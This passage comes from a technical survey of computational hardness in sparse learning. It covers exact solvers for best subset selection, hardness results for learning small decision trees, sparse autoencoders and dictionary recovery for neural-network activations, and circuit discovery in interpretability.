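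But the second step is sparse regression again, with Xv in place of y. The targets are cleaner, but noise is not the main source of the difficulty. In the earlier table of six elements and five triples, least squares quickly finds a dense vector that predicts 1 in every row, but compressing that vector to two features means finding an exact cover. The same difficulty arises with noisy data in the designs of Zhang and colleagues with d = 4k. Ordinary least squares has an error of at most 4σ²k/n on these designs, so a fast compression step would produce a k-sparse predictor with an error of at most 16σ²k/n. For small enough γ, no efficient proper learner can achieve that error unless NP is contained in P/poly.

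*Finding Simple Proofs for First-Order Optimization* (Thomsen, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same plan to computer-generated proofs that an optimisation algorithm converges at a certain rate. Each proof is a weighted sum of known inequalities, usually with many non-zero weights. Many weightings prove the same bound, so a second stage looks for one with few non-zero weights. The paper compares this to best subset selection, and uses exhaustive search only for small cases and Lasso-like penalties for larger ones.

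### When thresholding is enough

The simplest way to compress a dense vector is to keep its k largest coefficients. If the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, this is optimal, because the change in the predictions depends only on the squares of the deleted coefficients.

Thresholding can perform badly when features are correlated. Suppose all features have variance 1, ten nearly identical thermometers each have a coefficient of 0.1, and an unrelated feature has a coefficient of 0.3. For k = 1, thresholding keeps the unrelated feature because it has the largest coefficient, and the prediction error is about 1. Giving one thermometer a coefficient of 1 and dropping everything else reduces the error to about 0.09.

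Thresholding is safe when the coefficients of v, not just its predictions, are close to those of w*. Keeping only the k largest coefficients then at most doubles the distance to w*. The fast method of Chen and colleagues for designs with independent Gaussian entries relies on this. It gets a first estimate by iterative hard thresholding, discards the coefficients below a cut-off, and runs least squares on the remaining features. Its guarantee of about k log d samples requires that w* and the noise don't depend on X. If both may depend on X, no algorithm succeeds with far fewer than k² samples, even with unlimited running time.

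A dense fit can also show how much any compression must lose. Liu, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *OKRidge*, add a ridge penalty to the squared error and minimise

L(w) = ‖y − Xw‖² + λ₂‖w‖²

over k-sparse vectors. Let ŵ be the dense minimiser, which takes one linear system to compute, and let ω be the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Moving from ŵ to any other vector w raises L by at least (λ₂ + ω)‖w − ŵ‖², and a k-sparse w has to set at least d − k coefficients to zero. Every k-sparse w therefore satisfies

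L(w) ≥ L(ŵ) + (λ₂ + ω) · (sum of the d − k smallest squared coefficients of ŵ).

For uncorrelated features of equal scale, thresholding attains this bound and is therefore optimal. When d is larger than n, ω is zero and the bound depends entirely on the ridge penalty.

### How a solver proves that a model is optimal

Exact solvers combine such lower bounds with a search. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, give each feature j a switch zⱼ that is either 0 or 1, and minimise the squared error subject to

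−Mzⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ Mzⱼ and z₁ + … + z_d ≤ k.

A switch of 0 forces its coefficient to 0, and at most k switches can be 1. M must be at least as large as the absolute value of every coefficient in the best model. The problem is mixed-integer because the switches must be whole numbers but the coefficients need not be.

If the switches may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes convex and easy to solve. Bertsimas and colleagues show that the constraints then reduce to ‖w‖₁ ≤ Mk and a limit of M on the size of each coefficient, so the relaxed problem is a Lasso with this extra limit. Its minimum is a lower bound on the error of the best k-sparse model.

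Branch and bound improves this bound by splitting the problem:

1. Solve the relaxed problem for a lower bound, and use a fast heuristic to find a good k-sparse model. The error of the best model so far is an upper bound.
2. Pick a feature and create two subproblems, one with its switch fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1.
3. Compute a lower bound for each subproblem and discard it if the bound is no better than the best model so far.
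4. Continue splitting the remaining subproblems until none are left.

Without the column for {2,3,6}, the covering table's best two-column fit has an error of 1.5. With M = 1, the relaxed problem puts a weight of one half on each of the four remaining columns and has an error of 0. Splitting on {1,2,3} gives a lower bound of 0.6 without that column and 0.33 with it, so the overall lower bound is the smaller value, 0.33. A solver that stopped here would have an optimal model but could not prove that it was optimal. Since all six pairs of columns fit equally well, the solver can't rule out many of them before trying them.

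With the column for {2,3,6} restored, two columns fit perfectly. Once a heuristic finds them, the lower bound of 0 proves that they are optimal. Showing that no good sparse fit exists may require a long search, even though a good fit can be easy to certify once found.

Solvers report progress as the optimality gap, (upper bound − lower bound)/upper bound. In the example, the gap is 100% at the start and 78% after one split. If the gap is 1%, no k-sparse model has an objective value more than 1% below that of the returned model. This guarantee holds for any X, but it applies only to the objective the solver minimises, including any ridge term, and only if M was large enough.

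Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) point out in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* that the value of an approximate solution to the relaxed problem isn't a valid lower bound, because it is above the true minimum. Solvers instead use the solution's residuals to compute a dual bound, which is valid however rough the solution is.

Even a small gap can leave the guaranteed prediction error well above the statistical limit. With n = 100,000 and σ = 1, the total squared error is about 100,000, so a 1% gap allows up to about 1,000 in excess squared error. This can add on the order of 0.01 to the guaranteed prediction error, while the statistical limit for k = 10 and d = 10,000 is about 0.0007, ignoring constants.

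Even when the gap is zero, other sets of features may also fit well. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) adapts branch and bound to list every set of features whose loss is within a chosen percentage of the best. The solver discards a subproblem only if the lower bound on its loss exceeds that limit.

### Problem sizes and the ridge penalty

Before 2015, the standard software for best subset selection handled about 30 features. Bertsimas and colleagues used commercial solvers instead. They estimated that better software and hardware had together made these solvers about 200 billion times faster since the early 1990s. With thousands of samples and hundreds of features, they proved optimality in minutes. With 50 to 100 samples and 1,000 to 2,000 features, they found near-optimal models in minutes but needed hours to prove optimality.

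Later solvers exploit the structure of regression. L0BnB, introduced in *Sparse Regression at Scale* (Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab, 2020), updates one coefficient at a time and starts each subproblem from the previous solution. It adds a fixed penalty for each feature instead of fixing the number of features k, so a user with a strict limit on k has to search for a penalty that meets it.

L0BnB also uses the ridge penalty to improve its lower bounds. Its perspective formulation replaces wⱼ² in the penalty with wⱼ²/zⱼ, which leaves the penalty unchanged when the switch zⱼ is 1 but doubles it when zⱼ is one half. In the covering example, the relaxed solution with all switches at one half would therefore have twice the ordinary ridge penalty. A stronger ridge penalty increases this extra penalty on fractional solutions and allows the solver to discard subproblems sooner.

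The effect on running time is large. The following times are for n = 1,000, k = 10 and features with a correlation of 0.1. The reference penalty is the one that gives the best coefficient estimates when the relevant features are known.

| d | A tenth of the reference penalty | Reference penalty | Ten times the reference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
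| 100,000 | 9 minutes | 34 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | Gap of 23% after 4 hours | 19 minutes | 8 seconds |

The running time also depends on M, the limit on the size of the coefficients. With a million features and the reference penalty, it rose from two minutes with the smallest valid M to three hours with no limit.

OKRidge, which Liu and colleagues designed to find the terms in equations of motion, uses the dense-fit bound above and tightens it when necessary. The newest solvers run on graphics processors (GPUs), which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. The solver in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) takes about four minutes on problems with n = 10,000 and d = 100,000, compared with 25 minutes for L0BnB.

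Liu and Lodi's solver processes many subproblems together and closed the optimality gap on every problem they report. With n = d = 16,000, k = 10 and correlations of 0.9 between neighbouring features, it took 31 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi still had a gap of 100% after three hours. On a data set of customer transactions with n = 4,459 and d = 4,735, raising k from 6 to 10 multiplied the number of subproblems by 23, from 951 to 22,121, while the number of possible feature sets grew by a factor of about 10^11.

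### Do the worst cases matter in practice?

These results support the objection that NP-hardness concerns only artificial data. L0BnB has handled a genetic data set with 71 samples and 8.4 million features, most of them products of two original features. At the ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation, it took less than a minute to prove optimality for models with up to 15 features.

However, the benchmarks lack most of what makes sparse regression hard. In Liu and Lodi's simulated linear problems, the relevant features are evenly spaced, so with d = 16,000 they are 1,600 columns apart and practically uncorrelated. Neighbouring features are strongly correlated, but the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is about 0.05 for every d, so no combination of features comes close to cancelling. In the hard constructions, the relevant features are the ones that nearly cancel. The simulations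 also use thousands of samples for k = 10, while the evidence for hardness with unrestricted outputs extends only to k² samples, which is 100 here.

The ridge penalty removes much of the remaining difficulty by changing the problem. In the earlier example of heat flowing between two thermometers, the readings have a correlation of 0.999. If both columns have length 1, their difference has a squared length of 0.002. A ridge penalty with λ₂ = 1, which Liu and Lodi use for real data scaled in this way, then shrinks the two opposite coefficients by a factor of about 1,000. A solver can prove that its model is optimal for the penalised objective even though the model misses the heat flow. Ridge penalties can improve predictions when the data are noisy, but they also penalise the large, opposite coefficients that worst-case designs require.

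In their simulations, Hazimeh and colleagues also set M using the true relevant features, which an analyst wouldn't know. For real data, they set M to ten times the largest coefficient of a cross-validated model.

The solvers can fail even on ordinary simulated data. In these tests, the signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of Xw* divided by σ².

| What makes the problem harder | Solved | Not solved |
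|---|---|---|
| More noise (Lucas and colleagues, n = 3,000, d = 30,000) | Ratio of 1 in under 4 minutes | Ratio of 0.5 in 4 hours |
| More relevant features (Hazimeh and colleagues, n = 1,000, d = 10,000) | k = 15 in under 3 minutes | k = 20, gap of 10% after 2 hours |
| Fewer samples (Hazimeh and colleagues, d = 10,000, k = 10) | n = 1,000 in 11 seconds | n = 100, gap of 42% after 2 hours |
| Stronger correlations (Hazimeh and colleagues, n = 1,000, d = 100,000) | Correlation of 0.8 in 13 minutes | Correlation of 0.9, gap of 13% after 2 hours |

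The features in these tests are Gaussian and were not designed to encode a covering problem. A timeout doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm, and the solver may already have found the best model. But the failures occur where theory suggests the problem should be hard. With n = 100 and k = 10, for instance, the sample size is only slightly above k log(d/k), which is about 70.

### Whether the best fit predicts best

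Faster solvers made it possible to test whether best subset selection is worth the extra computation. Bertsimas and colleagues found in their simulations that it generally predicted better than the Lasso and forward stepwise regression. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) repeated and extended these simulations using Gurobi, with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6.

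Best subset selection generally predicted better than the Lasso when the signal was strong and worse when it was weak. Forward stepwise regression performed about as well as best subset selection, so finding the exact optimum made little difference to accuracy in these simulations.

A calculation for uncorrelated features shows why the winner changes. Suppose 10 of 100 features are relevant, and noise gives each least squares coefficient a standard error of 1. Best subset selection keeps the largest coefficients unchanged and deletes the rest, while the Lasso also shrinks the ones it keeps. With the best cut-off and the best penalty, the expected total squared errors of the coefficients are:

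| Size of the relevant coefficients | Selection without shrinkage | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 26 |
| 6 | 12 | 33 |

When the coefficients are small, many irrelevant features look as important as the relevant ones. Selection then does no better than setting every coefficient to zero, while shrinkage limits the error from each wrong choice. When the coefficients are large, selection is easy and shrinkage only adds error.

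A simplified relaxed Lasso performed best overall in Hastie and colleagues' comparison. It uses the Lasso to select features, then moves their coefficients part of the way back to their least squares values. It did about as well as the Lasso when signals were weak and about as well as best subset selection when they were strong. Like the Lasso, it doesn't guarantee a model with at most k features unless the user raises the penalty until only k remain.

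### Checking the data instead of the model

Checking that the data meet the conditions of a fast method's guarantee would also give confidence in the method, but Bertsimas and colleagues note that the Lasso's conditions are difficult to verify for a given X.

One easy test for restricted isometry uses the correlations between columns of X. If all columns have mean square 1 and no two have a correlation above c in absolute value, then ‖Xu‖²/n is within (k − 1)c of 1 for every k-sparse unit vector u. This proves restricted isometry when (k − 1)c is small. But chance correlations make the test weak. With n = 10,000 and d = 100,000 independent Gaussian features, the largest correlation is around 0.07, so the test can guarantee that Xu is nonzero only for k up to about 15. With high probability, ‖Xu‖/√n is actually at least about 1/2 for every unit vector u with up to 100 nonzero entries.

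Proving that a design is good means ruling out every sparse combination of features that nearly cancels. Finding the worst combination means searching over sets of features, and evidence from sparse PCA with a negative spike suggests that no fast method can do this reliably with far fewer than about k² rows. In practice, an analyst can often show that a design is bad by finding two or three features that nearly cancel, but usually can't prove that it is good.

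An optimality certificate avoids this problem because it applies to one fitted model instead of all sparse vectors. If a solver proves that its solution is optimal for the objective without a ridge term, the error bound for best subset selection applies to the returned model on any design matrix, provided the outcomes follow a k-sparse linear model with Gaussian noise.

### Choosing between the options

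The options differ mainly in which guarantee they give up:

| Method | Number of features | Guarantee on accuracy | Running time | Certificate of the best k-sparse fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | All d | Error of at most σ²d/n on any design | Fast | No |
| Lasso | Often more than k | Depends on γ or on ‖w*‖₁ | Fast | No |
| Dense fit cut down to k features | k | Only if the coefficients are accurate | Fast | Sometimes, from the ridge bound |
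| Greedy search and hard thresholding | A chosen limit s, usually above k | Fits nearly as well as the best k features if s is of order kκ, for the best methods | Fast | No |
| Exact solver, stopped early | At most k | Objective within the reported gap of the best | Set by the user | Partial |
| Exact solver, gap closed | At most k | Near the statistical limit on any design, without a ridge term | Unpredictable, exponential in the worst case | Yes |

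Exact solvers usually start from a model found by a fast heuristic, so if they are stopped early, the model they return is at least as good as the heuristic's. The optimality gap then bounds how much a better search could still improve the fit.

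## Decision trees and sparse explanations of neural networks

A fast method can find a good dense linear predictor even when no fast method can compress it to k features. The same problem arises with decision trees. A decision tree starts with a question about one feature, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction, called a leaf. In a tree for the diabetes clinic, the first question could be whether bmi is above 30, followed by a question about bp if it is and about ltg if it isn't. Each patient needs only two measurements, and a doctor can follow the reasoning. The size s of a tree is its number of leaves, which is four here.

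In the theory, the d features and the label are binary, and some decision tree with s leaves computes the correct label f. A proper learner must return a tree with at most s leaves, while an improper learner may return any rule. Many of these learners can make queries, meaning they can choose an input and see the value of f there. Queries are realistic when someone wants to rewrite a trained model as a tree because the model is accurate but hard to understand. In that case, f is the trained model.

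### Uniformly random inputs

Suppose each feature is an independent fair coin flip. Kushilevitz and Mansour found an improper query algorithm that learns trees of polynomial size in polynomial time. If we write the two values as +1 and −1, every function of the features is a weighted sum of products of features. For example, the tree "if x₁ = 1, output x₂, otherwise output x₃" equals

½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₃.

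Learning f is a linear regression on the 2^d products, which are uncorrelated under uniform inputs. For a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most s. Weights smaller than ε/s in absolute value therefore contribute at most ε to the mean square of f, and at most s²/ε weights are larger. The algorithm finds the large weights and predicts with the sign of the weighted sum of the corresponding products.

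To avoid listing all 2^d products, the algorithm splits them into those with and without x₁, splits each group again by x₂, and so on. It drops any group whose squared weights have a small sum. It estimates this sum from the values of f on pairs of inputs that agree on all features not yet used for splitting. Random examples almost never include such pairs, so the algorithm needs queries.

The resulting polynomial predicts well but isn't a tree. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out that evaluating a tree of depth D takes about D steps, while a polynomial of degree D can have about d^D terms to evaluate.

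*Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) also uses queries and uniform inputs, but its algorithm returns a tree with at most s leaves. If s is polynomial in d and the allowed error ε isn't too small, the algorithm runs in time d^(O(log log d)), slightly more than polynomial. When no tree of size s matches f exactly, the returned tree's error rate is at most ε higher than that of the best tree of that size.

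The algorithm relies on the influence of a feature, which is the probability that the output changes when a new coin flip replaces the feature's value. An earlier greedy method always splits on the most influential feature. For some targets, its tree needs nearly s^(log s) leaves to do better than guessing. Blanc and colleagues therefore try several candidate features at each split. They prove that one can simplify any tree with s leaves so that every split uses a feature with influence at least ε/log₂ s at that point in the tree, while changing the output on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The influences of all features add up to at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)²/ε features qualify. For s = 64 and ε = 0.1, that is 360 candidates, however large d is. The search only has to go about log₂(s/ε) splits deep, because random inputs rarely get further in a tree with s leaves.

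### Writing a known function as a small tree

Improper learning from queries remains easy when the inputs follow an arbitrary distribution. Bshouty's algorithm learns small trees in polynomial time, but it returns a more complicated kind of formula. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that proper learning becomes NP-hard. Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no polynomial-time query learner can always return a tree with at most s leaves and an error below a certain constant.

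The proof is a reduction from vertex cover. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The reduction has one feature per vertex, and f is 1 if the features equal to 1 are exactly the two ends of an edge. In the earlier graph with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, the input (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 1 and (1, 0, 0, 1) gives 0.

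When every feature is 0, a correct tree must follow a path that asks about at least one end of every edge. If the path asked about neither end of the edge 3–4, the input (0, 0, 1, 1) would also follow it and get the output 0, although f is 1. The questions on the path therefore form a vertex cover, for example vertices 1 and 3. In general, if the graph has m edges and its smallest cover has c vertices, a correct tree needs at least c + m leaves. Koch and colleagues modify f so that the size of the smallest tree determines c accurately enough to solve a hard version of the vertex cover problem.

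Queries don't help here because anyone with the list of edges can evaluate f immediately. The result holds even if the learner receives f as an explicit decision tree, together with the distribution of inputs. The only remaining task is to find a smaller tree, which an improper learner could avoid by returning the tree it was given. So even with an accurate black-box model of f, the problem of writing f as a small tree remains.

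Earlier hardness proofs covered only learners that see random examples, because the correct rule f in those proofs contained the solution to a covering problem. In one proof, f is an OR of the features in the smallest cover, so a learner that can query f could identify these features by trying inputs with a single 1.

The distribution of inputs matters because, under uniform inputs, the vertex-cover function is almost always 0. With 20 vertices, at most 190 of about a million inputs give 1, so a tree with a single leaf that outputs 0 is correct on nearly every input. Koch and colleagues therefore use a distribution concentrated on a small set of inputs on which any accurate tree must be large.

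In practice, a tree somewhat larger than necessary may be good enough. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves that the problem stays NP-hard for arbitrary distributions even if the tree may have C · s leaves, for any constant C. The proof combines r copies of f, each with its own features, and outputs 1 if an odd number of copies are 1. A tree must evaluate the copies one after another, so the sizes multiply. If a large cover forces a tree for one copy to have 10% more leaves than a small cover would, a tree for 25 copies needs about 11 times as many leaves as it would with a small cover. Under the stronger assumption that NP has no quasi-polynomial randomised algorithms, the factor can grow like 2^((log s)^γ) for any γ below 1.

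According to Koch and colleagues, the best known algorithm for arbitrary distributions is still one that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989. It runs in time d^(O(log s)) and can output a tree with that many leaves. With d = 100 and s = 16, this is about 10^8 leaves, ignoring constants, which is too many for a person to read.

The main results for trees of polynomial size are:

| Distribution of inputs | What the learner sees | Permitted output | Result |
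|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Queries | Any rule | Polynomial time |
| Uniform | Queries | Tree with s leaves | Time d^(O(log log d)) |
| Uniform | Random examples | Tree with s leaves | Time d^(O(log d)) |
| Arbitrary | Queries | Any rule | Polynomial time |
| Arbitrary | Random examples | Tree with d^(O(log d)) leaves | Time d^(O(log d)) |
| Arbitrary | Queries or a full description of f | Tree with s leaves | NP-hard |
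| Arbitrary | Queries | Tree with C · s leaves | NP-hard for every constant C |

The 2023 paper also concluded that even subexponential algorithms were unlikely, because they would give subexponential algorithms for Boolean satisfiability. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 weakens that conclusion and some stronger bounds for learners that see only random examples, but it doesn't affect the NP-hardness results.

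### Explaining an activation with a few directions

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into an activation, a list of n numbers. Single entries of this list often have no clear meaning. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, an arrangement called superposition. The activation is then approximately

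y = Xw*,

where X has a column for each of d directions and w* has k non-zero entries, one for each concept that is present. The matrix X is called a dictionary, and d is usually larger than n. Finding w* is a sparse regression problem in which the entries of the activation act as observations and the directions act as features.

Unlike predicting a patient's outcome, explaining an activation y requires a sparse vector with its non-zero entries in the right positions. We already know y, and when d is larger than n, infinitely many dense vectors reproduce it exactly without explaining anything. The freedom to output something other than a sparse vector, which improper learning allows, therefore doesn't help. The dictionary is also unknown and has to be learned from many activations.

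*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions different methods need to find w*. With d = 1,000,000 and k = 100, a search for a sparse vector can succeed with about 920 dimensions, ignoring constants. Reading off each concept with a fixed linear formula takes about 20,000, far more than the 4,096 in a typical transformer language model. This second number grows roughly as k², like the sample size that efficient regression seems to need, but it follows from restricting the method to linear formulas, not from an assumption about computation.

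Sparse coding solves a new Lasso problem for every activation, and it learns the dictionary by alternating between finding sparse vectors and adjusting X. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single formula, called the encoder:

ŵ = ReLU(Ay + b).

Here A is a matrix with d rows and n columns, b is a list of d numbers, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training adjusts A, b and X together so that Xŵ is close to y and ŵ is sparse. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines this as an amortised form of sparse coding, because it applies the same learned formula to every activation. The amortisation gap is how much worse the formula's output is than the best sparse vector.

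### What a single pass can't recover

Three directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others, show what an encoder can miss. Let A be the transpose of X, let b be zero, and give every concept that is present a strength of 1:

| Concepts present | Activation y | Ay | Encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
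| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one concept is present, the encoder's output is exactly right. When two are present, it identifies them correctly but halves their strengths. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so no method can distinguish this case from the absence of all concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this example to show that well-separated directions don't guarantee recovery. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that this simple encoder is optimal in general if nearly every activation contains at most one concept and no two directions have a positive inner product.

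Any other choice of A that fixes the second row makes another row wrong. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for every dictionary with d > n and every k ≥ 2. Let W = AX, so that the ReLU receives Ww*. If only concept 1 is present, the first entry of the output must be 1, so W₁₁ = 1. If concept 2 is also present, the first entry is W₁₁ + W₁₂ and must still be 1, so W₁₂ = 0. The same argument applies to every pair of concepts, so W must be the identity matrix, which has rank d. But AX has rank at most n < d, because the activation has only n dimensions.

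The theorem covers encoders that must recover the exact strengths of every k-sparse vector. It gives no lower bound on the average error, and it doesn't apply to encoders with a hidden layer or several rounds of computation.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes an encoder that runs matching pursuit, the greedy search described earlier. In each round, this version subtracts the chosen direction's contribution from the unexplained part of y without refitting all the strengths, but it can pick the same direction again later. With concepts 1 and 2 present, the strengths are 0.5 and 0.75 after two rounds and 0.88 and 0.94 after four, and both approach 1 with more rounds.

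*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates a classical guarantee that this encoder shrinks the unexplained part in every round as long as some direction still overlaps with it. The reconstruction therefore improves, but the selected directions could still be wrong. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) compares matching pursuit with an encoder based on iterative hard thresholding, with k = 32. Matching pursuit preserved language models' predictions better. The paper attributes this to matching pursuit removing very large components before they distort the smaller ones.

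### How much the shortcut costs

O'Neill and colleagues measured the loss on artificial data with d = 16, n = 8 and k = 3. Their score is the average correlation between the true and recovered strengths, so 1 is perfect. They compared the standard encoder with one that has a hidden layer and with methods that search separately for each activation:

| Given during training | Result |
|---|---|
| True strengths | A hidden layer of 1,024 units raised the score by about 0.1 |
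| True dictionary | A hidden layer raised the score by nearly 10%, and separate searches did best |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods |

The advantage of a hidden layer was slightly larger with d = 1,000, n = 200 and k = 20.

On activations from GPT-2, a small language model, with n = 768 and d = 16,896, the comparison was less clear:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average number of active directions | Median interpretability score |
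|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 0.061 | 36 | About 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 19 | About 0.6 |

For the last column, one copy of an AI model described when a direction was active, and another used the description to predict the direction's activity on new text. O'Neill and colleagues think their sparse coding was poorly tuned, and they can't fully explain why the hidden layer did so much better.

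A better encoder can't make up for a bad dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, using combinations of concepts that never occurred in training. For example, concept 1 might always appear with concept 2 in training but with concept 3 in the test, so an encoder that had learned to treat concept 2 as a sign of concept 1 would fail. With the true dictionary, a separate Lasso-type search for each activation detected concepts with about 97% accuracy for every d from 50 to 10,000. With the autoencoder's dictionary, the same search did barely better than the autoencoder's own encoder.

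More data helped sparse coding but not autoencoders. With d = 100, k = 10 and n = 47, sparse coding's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 training examples. But at d = 5,000, sparse coding also failed to learn the dictionary, and its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones. In both studies, a separate search did well when given the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's losses to its encoder, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle.

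The true dictionary is unknown for real language models, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the recovered strengths for eight text-classification tasks, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 94.6% for the autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. These differences are small, and an input can be useful to a classifier without corresponding to one of the model's concepts.

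*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argues for keeping the encoder simple, because the network itself probably can't use a concept that takes an iterative search to recover. A more powerful encoder might therefore find directions that play no part in the network's computation. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a single linear step is too restrictive, because the activations result from many layers of computation.

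### Which dictionaries guarantee recovery

The simplest condition concerns the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) applies a classical result to autoencoders. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1),

orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits the strengths after each selection, finds the right k directions from a noiseless activation. So does basis pursuit, which looks for the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values.

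This condition is too strict for typical autoencoders. For the GPT-2 autoencoder with about 36 active directions, the coherence μ would have to be below 0.014, but Welch's bound implies that any 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.035. The guarantee can therefore cover at most 14 active directions, even with the best possible dictionary of that size. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a milder condition that adds up each direction's cosines with the directions most similar to it, so a single similar pair matters less.

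Restricted isometry allows many more active directions, and basis pursuit succeeds with about k log(d/k) dimensions, which is about 220 for the GPT-2 example, ignoring constants. Random dictionaries of this size satisfy the condition with high probability, but a learned dictionary isn't random, and certifying restricted isometry for a particular matrix seems to be hard. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that make the sparse vector identifiable. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports a successful check of coherence and sparsity, but the check used the learned directions, which may differ from the true ones.

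One hardness theorem applies directly to trained encoders. Unless NP is contained in P/poly, no efficient proper learner succeeds on the fixed design matrix of Zhang and colleagues, even with information computed in advance for that matrix. An encoder's trained weights are such information, so if that matrix is the dictionary, no encoder of polynomial size, however many layers it has, finds a nearly optimal k-sparse vector for every activation. But the matrix encodes a covering problem, and there is no evidence that the dictionaries of language models resemble it, so the theorem is only an analogy for real networks.

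### Finding a small circuit

A sparse vector describes one activation. To explain how a network produces a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyse how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are made of layers of simple neurons and also occur inside transformers.

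In the basic version, the algorithm receives a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within the limit that gives the same output as the network on that input. Many variants of this problem are NP-hard. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and under several relaxations that allow approximate or occasionally wrong answers. Some versions that require the circuit to match the network on every input are even harder.

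The search resembles best subset selection, with neurons in place of features, but neither set of theorems implies the other. Both are worst-case results, so circuits in trained networks may be easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues take the difficulties of existing methods as evidence against this, but a method can fail on a problem that a better algorithm would solve.

A weaker goal, finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, is easy. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. An algorithm can list the neurons in any order and use binary search to choose how many to remove from the top. Since the behaviour is intact with no neurons removed and gone with all of them removed, the search finds a point where removing one more neuron breaks it. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons.

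Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example to distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are bits, and the network adds the outputs of six components modulo 2. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ and 0, so the network outputs x₂.

| Kind of circuit | Example | What breaks the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Components 1 to 5 | Removing component 1 |
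| Locally minimal | Components 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one component |
| Subset-minimal | Components 2 and 4 | Removing any group of components |
| Cardinally minimal | Component 1 | No smaller circuit exists in the network |

Components 2 and 3 cancel, but a search that removes one component at a time keeps both. Greedy algorithms for regression have a similar weakness when features are useful or useless only in combination. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeated greedy removal always reaches a locally minimal circuit, using a number of tests that grows at most quadratically in the size of the network.

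Their tests use verification software to prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's over a whole region of inputs, while standard methods check only a sample. On image-recognition networks, circuits that passed the sampled checks could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the search by inferring connections between neurons with a Lasso-type fit. The fit runs in polynomial time, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right connections. It could choose the wrong ones when neurons have strongly correlated activity, just as the Lasso can choose the wrong features when features are correlated.

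### Training the network to be sparse

One can train a network so that its small circuits are easier to find, instead of searching for them in an ordinary network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with most weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix, as iterative hard thresholding does with regression coefficients. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

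They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They held components outside the circuit fixed at their average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in an ordinary dense model with the same overall prediction loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One node detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

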